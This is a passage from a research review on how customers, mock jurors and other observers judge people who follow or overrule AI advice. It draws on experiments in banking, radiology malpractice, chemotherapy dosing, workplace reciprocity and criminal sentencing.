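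An adviser's discretion can also deter people from relying on advice. In the experimental financial market of *Till Tech Do Us Part*, fear of betrayal made participants less willing to rely on a human adviser, which lowered their earnings by 20%. They didn't show this fear with an algorithm, even though the risk of betrayal was the same. The German bank had told customers that the manager had no incentive to mislead them, which may be why the manager's freedom to depart from the AI's advice didn't deter them.

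A customer who sees an adviser override the AI has to choose which of them to follow. Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, showed 804 people an investment decision on which an algorithm and a human expert disagreed. Participants who thought well of either source were more inclined to follow it. The study measured intentions rather than actual investments, but it suggests that a visible override would divide customers according to views they already held. A bank that wants the extra trust a human brings may therefore prefer to advertise the adviser's authority to change the AI's advice but keep individual disagreements private.

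### When the AI catches the adviser's mistake

Customers may later learn that the adviser was wrong and the AI was right. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested a related situation with 157 people, who played students planning their courses with an adviser. In half of the versions, the adviser failed to notice that the student had picked an invalid course. Advisers working alone later found the problem in a rule book. Other advisers asked an AI to check the schedule, or worked with an AI that monitored the conversation and flagged the problem unprompted. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

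The mistake lowered every measure of trust in the adviser, even though someone always corrected it. For example, when participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to use the adviser again, their ratings were lower after a mistake.

| Who checked the schedule | No mistake | Mistake, later corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| AI, at the adviser's request | 6.10 | 4.89 |
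| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The adviser seems to lose less trust when an AI does the checking, but the differences between the three drops were not statistically reliable, and the groups had only 22 to 29 people each. Trust in the AI did not detectably differ between participants who watched it catch an error and those who saw a conversation without one. Trust in the adviser and AI as a team fell on two of three questions.

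*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports a similar experiment across several fields. An expert's failure lowered all eight ratings of the expert and had no significant effect on trust in the AI or the team. The study didn't test whether the effect on the expert was larger than the effect on the AI, so it can't rule out that trust in the AI changed too.

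Kim and colleagues infer that people hold the human adviser responsible, though they didn't ask participants about this directly. The AI in their study was also always right and never explained its advice, so participants had little to judge it by.

### Overruling an AI that was right

The adviser in that experiment overlooked a problem and then accepted the correction. An adviser who overrules a correct AI has seen the right answer and rejected it, which is harder to excuse as an oversight. Trust in the adviser would probably fall at least as far, although neither the bank study nor the course-planning study tested this. (Mock jurors have judged doctors in that position, and the next section takes up their verdicts.)

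The effect of an override should also depend on whether the adviser overrules a recommendation to invest or a warning against it. When the bankers wrongly advised against the loan at 20%, a customer who followed their advice kept €100 and missed about €73 in interest. If the loan at 16% had defaulted, a customer who followed the bankers' advice to invest would have lost €100 despite the AI's warning. People are likely to remember a loss but may barely notice a missed gain, so advisers who care about their reputation have a reason to overrule an AI mainly when it recommends taking a risk, even if its warnings are wrong just as often.

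The AI might gain some trust after a bad override, because being right when an expert disagreed is more impressive than spotting an invalid course. But if people react as they did in the course-planning experiment, the adviser will lose trust and the AI won't gain any. In that case, removing the adviser wouldn't solve the bank's problem. On the four loans where its customers received identical advice, those who heard it from the AI alone were no more likely to make the recommended choice afterward than before.

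## Doctors judged after rejecting a correct AI finding

A doctor who overrules a correct AI may have to defend the decision in court. Several teams have asked members of the public to act as jurors and judge such doctors. In most of these experiments, jurors held the decision to reject the AI's finding against the doctor, in addition to the harm to the patient. But in a case about a missed brain bleed, they blamed the doctor much less when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, or that the doctor had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

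### Standard and nonstandard advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor consults the hospital's AI system, which recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and in every version the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. They didn't give a verdict, so the ratings don't show how many of them would have found the doctor liable.

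Doctors who accepted a standard recommendation scored 5.77 on average, and those who rejected one scored 3.87. The gap was much smaller for nonstandard recommendations, where doctors scored 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting.

The same two penalties explain all four of the jurors' scores, whether the AI's advice was standard or nonstandard. Going against the AI lowered a doctor's score by 1.22 points, both among doctors who gave the standard dose (4.55 against 5.77) and among those who gave the nonstandard dose (3.87 against 5.09). Giving the nonstandard dose lowered the score by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Doctors who rejected standard advice received both penalties, so they scored 1.90 points lower than those who accepted it. Doctors who rejected nonstandard advice were penalized for going against the AI but avoided the penalty for unusual treatment, so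 they scored only 0.54 points lower than those who accepted it.

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would punish doctors for following unusual advice from an AI, because courts favour standard care. On these ratings, a doctor who receives such advice gains nothing by giving standard care instead. The experiment had no version without an AI, so it can't show whether doctors are better off legally with or without one.

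The analysis covers the 1,356 people who remained after exclusions. Most of those excluded were the 693 who failed questions checking whether they had understood the story. The exclusions were uneven, leaving 401 people in the group that read about a doctor accepting standard advice but only 284 in the group that read about a doctor rejecting nonstandard advice. This can distort a comparison, but Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they included everyone.

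### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who was facing a lawsuit. Of these participants, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed lung cancer. They answered yes or no to the question "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" meant siding with the patient or the patient's family.

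Each participant read one of five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports what share of each group sided against the radiologist.

| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
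| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

More than half of the participants blamed the radiologist even when no AI was involved. When the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, the share rose by 16.6 percentage points (p = 0.01). The cancer case showed a similar rise of 13.5 points. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not detectably reduce blame unless participants also learned how rarely it missed anything.

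### What the error rates did

Disclosing the AI's false alarms cut blame in the brain-bleed case from 72.9% to 48.8%, which is no higher than when the radiologist worked without an AI. In the cancer case, the same disclosure lowered blame by less than 6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 136 people in each group. A rough calculation suggests that the effect of disclosure does differ between the two cases, so a lawyer couldn't count on it to reduce blame for every diagnosis. Bernstein's team suggest that jurors may respond to how severe they think each illness and its outcome are.

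In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains the effect of the error rates by saying that people tend to think "AI is magic" and become more sympathetic once they learn that it makes mistakes. That fits the false alarms well. It fits the third row of the table less well, because blame in the brain-bleed case fell from 50% to 34% even though an AI that is wrong about only 1% of its all-clears sounds reliable. Participants may have reasoned that if such a reliable system missed the bleed too, it must have been very hard to see.

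A high rate of false alarms is also a weaker excuse than participants thought. If 5 in 100 scans of this kind show a bleed, an alarm that is right half the time raises the chance of a bleed from 5% to 50%, and a careful radiologist would surely take another look. A patient's lawyer could make this argument in a real trial, but the participants never heard it.

### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026, Bernstein's team published a second experiment, in *Nature Health*, about a radiologist who does take another look. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the scenario, in which a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots but can worsen a brain bleed, and orders a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist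 reports no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

The 282 participants read one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it, and 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. In the second, the radiologist read the scan without the AI, then again after seeing its result, and came to the same conclusion both times. In this version, 74 of 140 participants (53%) found against the radiologist. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

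The first figure is close to the 72.9% from the 2025 experiment, and the second to the 56.3% for a radiologist working without an AI. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but reading the scan twice seems to have removed most of the extra blame.

The second radiologist was no more accurate than the first. Both missed the bleed, and the second missed it twice, once after a correct warning, so participants must have been responding to how the radiologist worked.

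Participants may have been rewarding effort. Borrowers in the Netspar lending experiment similarly held it against a lender who put little work into a decision, and *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases*, a study of lawsuits against auditors, found that jurors pay attention to how much work an auditor does. But participants may also have valued the second radiologist's independence in forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. The team could tell the two explanations apart by adding a radiologist who reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's warning, which takes the same effort but gives up the independent first reading.

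### When the judge relies on a medical expert

American juries hear experts hired by each side, then decide whether a doctor was negligent. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the question, so the views of other doctors matter more than those of the public. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the chemotherapy experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at four German university hospitals. They asked the doctors to imagine being the medical expert in the lawsuit and everyone else to imagine being a juror. The average ratings, alongside those from 2020, were as follows.

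| The AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All the groups rated a doctor who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it. None of the three newer groups reliably distinguished between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice.

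German doctors gave higher ratings overall than American or German laypeople, but they were no more forgiving of a colleague who rejected the AI's advice. Averaged over both kinds of advice, rejecting it lowered ratings by 0.50 points among German doctors, 0.42 among American laypeople and 0.19 among German laypeople.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the German doctors, like the laypeople, gave weight to both standard care and the AI's advice. The evidence that the doctors gave weight to standard care is thin. They rated a colleague who accepted a nonstandard dose as highly as one who accepted the standard dose, and their ratings would fit a simpler rule of favouring whoever follows the AI. The sample was also small, and doctors who volunteer for a survey at a university hospital may differ from those whom courts appoint.

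Like the American study, the replication found a penalty for going against the AI, but it was only about a third as large as in 2020 (0.42 points compared with 1.22). This doesn't support Tobia and colleagues' prediction that the legal incentive to accept an AI's advice would grow as AI became more common. However, attitudes may have changed less than the penalty did, because the newer survey worded its question differently and told participants that the treatment had definitely caused the harm.

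The claim that people judge accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice "equally" needs some care. The researchers decided in advance to count two ratings as equivalent if they could rule out a difference of half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points in the American sample. By that measure, the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice would also count as small. Better evidence for the claim is the gap for nonstandard advice, which was only 0.13 points among the Americans and probably no more than 0.41.

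### Blame for the override and blame for the harm

The patient is harmed in every version of these four experiments, so harm can't explain why participants blamed one doctor more than another. The differences in blame reflect something about going against the AI. But no participant judged a doctor whose patient recovered, so the experiments can't show how much of the blame comes from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known.

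Hindsight affects experts as well as jurors. In a case described by AHRQ, the US agency for health-care quality, a radiologist who was short of breath read his own chest X-ray as consistent with pneumonia. He later died of a heart attack and fluid in the lungs. Several radiologists who knew how he had died then described the same X-ray as consistent with fluid in the lungs. In the research on auditors, knowing about a loss even changed jurors' view of how much work an auditor should do in general.

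An override may also look worse to jurors than it was, because they know that the AI was right about this patient, whereas the radiologist knew only that it had raised an alarm. An AI that is right in one case may still be less accurate than the radiologist overall. Lawsuits add to the problem because they come only from overrides that went wrong. If a radiologist dismisses 100 alarms and is right about 97 of them, a jury may hear about one of the three mistakes but none of the correct dismissals.

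An experiment could measure the effect of hindsight by having the doctor override the AI in every version and varying whether the patient is harmed. *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006) reports two experiments close to this design, using computerised decision aids, an older kind of diagnostic software. In the first, 59 undergraduates read about a doctor who made a correct or incorrect diagnosis with or without an aid. They gave the doctor less credit for a correct diagnosis and less blame for a wrong one when the doctor had used an aid. But the doctor didn't defy the aid in this experiment.

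The second experiment did include doctors who defied the aid, but only in cases with bad outcomes. The participants, 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates, put less blame on a doctor who agreed with the aid, or who followed it against their own opinion, than on a doctor who didn't use one. They blamed a doctor who defied the aid about as much as one who had no aid. But in a 2025 study, a radiologist who contradicted a correct AI drew more blame than one without an AI. The results may differ because people now expect more of the software, but the cases are too different to tell.

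A survey of 600 women having mammograms in Milan avoids the problem of a known injury. The women considered hypothetical reports in which an AI agreed or disagreed with the radiologist, then answered questions about their trust in the radiologist and thoughts of legal action. *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography*, an EMJ article on the survey, reports that disagreement lowered trust. Disagreeing with an AI can apparently lower trust in a doctor before anyone knows which of them is right.

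### The AI's finding as evidence about the scan

Even with the harm held constant, some of the extra blame in the radiology cases may be for missing the bleed rather than for overriding the AI. Participants never saw the scan, so when told that an AI had found the bleed, they could reasonably conclude that it was visible and that a competent radiologist should have seen it. Researchers could test this with a version in which the radiologist works alone and an AI finds the bleed only later, when lawyers are preparing the case. Participants would still learn that the bleed was detectable, but the radiologist would have had no AI finding to reject.

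Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, ran a mock trial by sending jury-eligible Americans a DVD about a patient with suspected appendicitis. In some versions the doctor had used a decision aid that scores symptoms. Jurors were told the symptoms, and they were more likely to side with a doctor who operated when there were many or held back when there were few. Whether the doctor had used the aid made no difference to the verdict. Perhaps jurors have less need of a decision aid's result when they can judge the medical evidence for themselves.

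Among jurors who found the doctor liable, those who had watched a doctor defy the aid wanted a harsher penalty. People also punish those who defy advice in money games, so the reaction isn't limited to medicine. *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), an earlier conference report on the trial, described 655 jurors and also found an effect on verdicts when the doctor ignored an aid that pointed to appendicitis. The 2008 summary does not include this effect on verdicts, so it is doubtful, but both reports include the harsher punishment.

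### The pressure to agree with a machine

If jurors punish doctors for rejecting a correct AI finding, doctors may begin to accept incorrect ones. Baird raises this objection in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, arguing that radiologists have a reason to go along with false alarms because, if they disagree with the AI and are mistaken, the disagreement will be used against them. Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. In the stroke case, the harm could be greater, because a false alarm about a bleed might keep someone from getting a drug they need.

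The chemotherapy experiments support the objection. Tobia and colleagues point out that participants rated doctors who accepted the AI's advice as more reasonable than doctors who rejected it, even though the accepted advice was bad, since the treatment did harm. A doctor concerned only about being sued is therefore safer making a mistake by following the AI than by rejecting its advice.

It is less clear whether the fear of a lawsuit changes what doctors do. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, first without an AI and then with what the radiologists believed were several AI programs. The researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. On the four X-rays that showed cancer but were labeled "normal", radiologists failed to order a follow-up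 scan 2.7% of the time without the AI results and 33% with them. On the eight clear X-rays labeled "abnormal", unnecessary follow-ups rose from 51.4% to 86%.

Those figures come from a session in which radiologists believed the AI's results would stay in the patient's file. When they believed the results would be deleted, they ordered unnecessary follow-ups 80.5% of the time and missed 26.7% of the cancers. Bernstein and colleagues take this as a sign that agreeing with an AI on the record feels legally safer. But the analysis covers only five radiologists, so the difference in unnecessary follow-ups amounts to about two readings in 40, and the difference in missed cancers could be chance. Most of the deference to the AI remained when the radiologists expected its results to be deleted. They also knew that no real patient could sue them, so the record may have affected them less than it would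 in a hospital.

Evidence from auditing supports the same conclusion. *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008) found that 118 practitioners relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high.

Only two of the 65 radiologists surveyed in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought its false alarms were acceptably rare. People can be influenced by advice they say they distrust, but frequent false alarms probably lead users to ignore a tool, regardless of how a jury might judge them for it.

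Doctors also fear blame for agreeing too readily. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that relying on an AI without thinking critically could count as negligence, and one was unsure how recording a decision to accept or reject its advice would affect their liability. *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (McCombs School of Business, 2025) summarises an argument by Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a co-author that it is unrealistic to expect doctors to know when to override an AI and when to trust it, and that hospitals should help them decide.

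Disclosing error rates answers part of the objection. In the brain-bleed case, participants who were told that the AI raised many false alarms blamed a radiologist who dismissed its alarm no more than one who had no AI, which removes the legal reason to give in to every alarm. But disclosure may encourage deference to all-clears. Telling participants that only 1% of the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced blame for a radiologist who had missed the same bleed. Doctors who came to expect that leniency would have less reason to look closely at a scan the AI had cleared.

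Reading the scan first without the AI deals with deference more directly, since it rewards doctors for forming their own opinion. It also takes time, which Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), leaving each practice to decide whether the legal protection is worth it. The 2026 experiment covered only a radiologist who kept the same conclusion in both readings. If hospitals record both, some records will show a radiologist who spotted a bleed and then dropped the finding because the AI had cleared the scan. Jurors might well be harsher on that radiologist than on one who had overruled the AI, and doctors who expected this would have a legal reason to stand by what they saw.

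## Observers who see a person and an AI disagree about conduct

The jurors who judged radiologists knew that a patient had suffered and that the AI had given the right warning. In many disagreements, observers have to take sides even though nothing that happens later can show who was right. For example, a manager and an AI may disagree about whether an employee behaved badly, or a judge and an AI about whether a woman who killed a violent husband should go to prison.

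In experiments on such disagreements, observers mostly cared little whether a verdict or piece of advice came from a person or an AI. They cared much more about what someone had done and what the advice recommended. Only one experiment, in which people could defy advice about sharing money, involves overrides in the strict sense. In the others, a person and an AI give opposite verdicts on the same case, and neither has rejected a recommendation from the other.

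### Refusing to help someone who never helps

Suppose a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take her night shift, and he refuses. His refusal looks mean if she always covers for others, but it may be fair if she keeps dodging shifts herself.

The example comes from research on indirect reciprocity, which means helping people who have a good reputation, even if they have never helped you. Game theorists call refusing to help "defection", or "justified defection" when the person refused is known for not helping others.

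In theories of indirect reciprocity, cooperation generally depends on observers approving of justified defection, such as refusing to help a shirker. If colleagues think worse of anyone who refuses a request, a worker who turns down a shirker may be refused help himself later. Helping everyone is safer, so the shirker keeps getting help and has no reason to change. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, simulated a population in which each act of help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Cooperation, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached about 0.75 when observers approved of justified defection and about 0.51 when they condemned it.

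Real observers seem to do neither. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, ran three experiments in Japan with 200 people each. The experiments used the night shift, a neighbour who asks for personal advice, and a game in which players could give each other money. Participants rated the person who helped or refused on a scale from 3 to 15. The median ratings were as follows.

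| What the person did | Night shift | Personal advice | Money game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helped someone with a good reputation | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused someone with a good reputation | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped someone with a bad reputation | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused someone with a bad reputation | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Ratings of justified defection clustered around nine, the midpoint of the scale. A mixture of approving and disapproving observers would have produced two separate peaks, so most participants apparently withheld judgement.

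A larger experiment, with 1,850 responses, also gave a reputation to the person who was asked for help. In *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025), refusing someone usually lowered the refuser's reputation by one level, from good to neutral or from neutral to bad, but refusing a person with a bad reputation left it unchanged. In some of the simulations, this was enough to sustain almost full cooperation, so observers may not need to approve of such refusals. In others, where mistakes were more common and new strategies rarer, cooperation settled at about a third.

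Observers may hold back because they can't see why someone refused. A colleague who refuses to help a shirker may want to teach them a lesson or may just want an evening at home. Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, notes that people who refuse may lose reputation when others don't recognise the refusal as punishment.

### A human manager and an AI manager

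This hesitation makes justified defection useful for studying reactions to AI, because people with a firm opinion tend to side with whoever shares it. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, participants were more likely to accept an AI's moral verdict the better it matched their own moral and political values, even after accounting for their general attitude to AI. People who are undecided about a refusal have less of an opinion for the verdict to match.

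*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* therefore asked participants to rate an employee who had refused to help a coworker with a bad reputation. Most again gave ratings close to neutral. They then saw a manager, either a person or an AI, judge the refusal as good or bad. Participants were somewhat less willing to accept a negative verdict than a positive one, but whether the manager was human made no significant difference.

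In a second study, participants saw two managers disagree about the refusal. Some saw a person and an AI, and others saw two people or two AIs. Participants favoured the AI over the person when the AI approved of the refusal and the person condemned it. They had no clear preference when the AI condemned the refusal and the person approved, or when both managers were human or both were AIs.

I don't think this rules out a general preference for AI. The researchers argue that it does, because such a preference should have appeared in both kinds of mixed pair. But suppose people have two slight preferences, one for approving verdicts and one for AI, each worth 0.2 points on some scale. An AI that approves then scores 0.4 higher than a person who condemns. When the person approves and the AI condemns, the two preferences cancel, and in pairs of the same type the approving manager scores only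 0.2 higher. A study able to detect 0.4 but not 0.2 would find the reported pattern. The first study offers some support for a preference for approval, but none for a preference for AI. The post gives the direction of the preference but not its size, so both explanations remain open.

The researchers tentatively attribute the result to perceived motives. A human manager who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI that approves may seem to be applying a rule. They didn't measure what motives participants saw. If this were the whole explanation, an approving AI should arguably also have done better than a condemning AI, because its approval would look just as impersonal.

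There is better evidence that people read motives into human decisions, though it comes from imagined scenarios. In six experiments by Chao and Choi (2026), more than 2,500 people imagined that a manager or an AI had decided their own workplace dispute, with a bonus or promotion at stake. Participants thought favourable decisions were fair from either, but they thought unfavourable ones were fairer from an AI because it seemed less emotional and more impartial. The difference disappeared when the researchers reminded them that algorithms often copy human biases.

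By the same reasoning, observers should accept condemnation more readily from an AI manager than from a human one, but in the first manager study they didn't. Perhaps people look for bias mainly when a decision hurts them. Observers reading about someone else's night shift have no promotion to lose and less reason to wonder about office politics.

The disagreements people encounter will depend partly on the AI. Pires and colleagues asked 21 language models to judge people who had helped or refused others, using 43,200 short scenarios. They found that nearly all the models approved of helping a well-reputed person and condemned refusing one, but the models differed on justified defection. Within most model families, newer and larger versions approved of it more often. Those models are now old. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), models approved of punitive refusals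 more readily when the prompt explained the payoffs or the need to resist free riders. An employer could therefore get either verdict on justified defection by choosing the model and the instructions, and employees who knew that might stop seeing the AI's approval as impersonal.

### Punishing people who defy advice

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied real overrides with money at stake. Sixty people each chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Before choosing, some read advice written by a person or GPT-4 to take either the selfish or the generous option, while others read no advice.

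A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged every combination of choice and advice. They learned what the advice had recommended and who had written it, but didn't read the text. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishment. The person they punished lost three points for every point spent. A hundred points were worth £4. The researchers randomly selected a tenth of the evaluators and carried out one punishment decision from each.

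The average numbers of points that evaluators spent were as follows.

| Choice and advice | Advice from a person | Advice from an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish, defying generous advice | 6.21 | 6.03 |
| Selfish, following selfish advice | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Generous, defying selfish advice | 2.24 | 2.21 |
| Generous, following generous advice | 1.71 | 1.74 |

The paper prints 1.17, but its regression implies 1.71. Without advice, evaluators spent 5.41 points on selfish choices and 1.92 on generous ones.

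Selfish people who had defied generous advice drew 1.78 more points of punishment than those who had followed selfish advice. Whether they had defied a person or an AI made no detectable difference. The sample was large enough for the confidence intervals to rule out a gap of more than about half a point in either direction. Evaluators had to answer a question about the source of the advice before each decision, so they are unlikely to have overlooked it.

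Evaluators also punished people who gave money away against selfish advice by 0.50 points more than those who gave on generous advice. Leib and colleagues take the larger gap for selfish choices as a sign that evaluators weren't simply penalising defiance. But the gaps are closer in proportional terms. Defiance raised punishment by 41% for selfish choices and 29% for generous ones, so part of the difference may arise because people already spend more on punishing selfishness.

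The penalty for giving against advice is surprising, because someone who gives away 40 points after reading advice to keep them has, if anything, shown more generosity than someone who was advised to give. Some evaluators may have thought that keeping the points was sound advice, or that people should respect advice whatever it recommends. The effect is small, but it conflicts with the idea that observers reward a good motive.

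Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decider and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (all the decider's) to 100 (all the adviser's). For selfish choices, the average rating was 37.8 when the decider had followed a person's advice and 35.7 when they had followed an AI's. It fell to 15.9 when they had gone against a person's advice and 16.6 when they had gone against an AI's. The pattern was similar for generous choices. Going against advice therefore shifted about 20 points of responsibility onto the decider. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made a difference of only about two points, and only when the decider had followed the advice. Leib and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

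Other research has found that observers assign more responsibility to people who work with an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), about 1,800 people across four experiments read about a two-member bank team whose lending work had gone wrong, in most versions by harming customers. Participants held a person paired with an AI 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, than a person paired with another human. The experiments weren't preregistered, but the result appeared in all four.

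The two sets of results may differ because nobody in the bank scenarios could tell which member of the team had made the error. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people then assign responsibility to whoever seems freer to act, which is usually the human. In the advice experiment, everyone knew who had made the choice. An override leaves even less doubt about who is responsible, because the person has visibly rejected the adviser's recommendation.

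Judgements of car crashes fit this explanation. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described cars with two drivers, one of whom could override the other. When one driver overrode a partner who was on a safe course, and the car killed a pedestrian, people blamed the driver who had erred. In the first study, the error raised blame by about 63 points, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made almost no difference. When both drivers had erred, people blamed the human 17 points more than the machine. Because the outcome showed who was wrong, hindsight may have influenced these judgements.

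### Jurors with two conflicting recommendations

In Japan, members of the public sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the sentence. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked what such jurors would do if a judge and an AI recommended different sentences. They expected jurors to side with the judge in cases that call for sympathy, because people tend to think AI doesn't understand feelings.

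In the first experiment, participants read about a woman who had strangled her husband in his sleep, either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house. Participants learned that a very experienced judge and an AI that had studied a great deal of case law had the same information. One recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants then rated their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

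The circumstances of the killing had a large effect. The average was 3.43 for the abused wife and 5.20 for the wife who was fed up. It was 3.64 for the son whose mother wanted to die and 5.98 for the other son. Swapping the recommendations of the judge and the AI had no detectable effect in either experiment, whether or not the case called for sympathy. By a rough calculation, each experiment would probably have detected a difference of about half a point.

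The experiments were preregistered, but the main analysis excludes about half of the participants in each because they answered at least one question about the story wrongly. That left 787 people in the first experiment and 860 in the second. They were the most careful readers, who may also be the most likely to form their own view of a case.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors deferred equally to the judge and the AI. Their results can't establish this, because every participant received two opposite recommendations. If jurors would average 4.5 with no recommendations, and each recommendation moved them one point towards it, the two effects would cancel and the average would stay at 4.5. It would also stay there if jurors ignored both recommendations. Adding a group that received no recommendations wouldn't distinguish these cases, but adding one group that heard only from the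 judge and another that heard only from the AI would.

I suspect that many jurors did ignore both. The details of a killing give people plenty to form an opinion on, and a bare recommendation with no reasons adds little. Jurors who could see the symptoms in the mock appendicitis trial likewise reached the same verdict whether or not the doctor had used a decision aid. (Whether people think it fair for courts to use algorithms is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

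### How much of this is about motive

These results may mean that observers respond to what a person did and why they seem to have done it, and much less to the person's disagreement with a machine. The claim about machines has good support. Evaluators didn't punish defying an AI more than defying a human adviser, as they should have if people regarded defying an AI as an offence in itself. Jurors favoured neither the judge nor the AI, and a single manager's verdict was about as acceptable from a human as from an AI.

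This also changes how to interpret the malpractice verdicts. Jurors thought worse of doctors who rejected an AI's finding, but the experiments on chemotherapy and brain scans did not test how jurors would judge a doctor who rejected a colleague's finding. Some of the extra blame may be for ignoring a warning, whether it came from an AI or a person.

The evidence that content matters comes mainly from the advice experiment, where the same selfish choice was punished more or less severely depending on what the advice had recommended. The jury experiments support a weaker claim, that jurors responded to the facts of the case. They do not show that either recommendation influenced the jurors. In the manager study, the content of the verdicts mattered in only one kind of pair, and two slight preferences would explain that result equally well.

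Motive is the weakest part of the explanation, because none of these studies asked observers what motives they saw. Observers assigned more responsibility to people who defied advice, which suggests that they considered the choice more deliberate. But a deliberate act of generosity should have earned some leniency, and evaluators instead punished it slightly more. A direct test would show observers a manager who overrules an AI's verdict, ask them why they think the manager did it, and only then ask whether they accept the decision. Some of the managers could give a reason, which should affect acceptance a great deal if observers are guessing at motives and very little otherwise.

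The ratings from Japan suggest that it should also matter whether an override helps or hurts the person it affects. If an AI advises a manager to refuse a day off to someone who never covers for colleagues, and the manager grants it anyway, the team sees a person with a bad reputation get help. Participants in the night-shift experiment rated such help at 12 out of 15, almost as high as helping someone with a good reputation. If the AI advises granting the day off and the manager refuses, the team sees justified defection, which the same participants rated at 9. Observers might therefore admire overrides in someone's favour and withhold judgement about overrides against them, whatever they think of AI. However, the helper in the experiment gave up his own evening, while a manager who grants the day off leaves the rest of the team to cover the shift, so the team may admire the override less.

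## Officials and examiners who may depart from an algorithm

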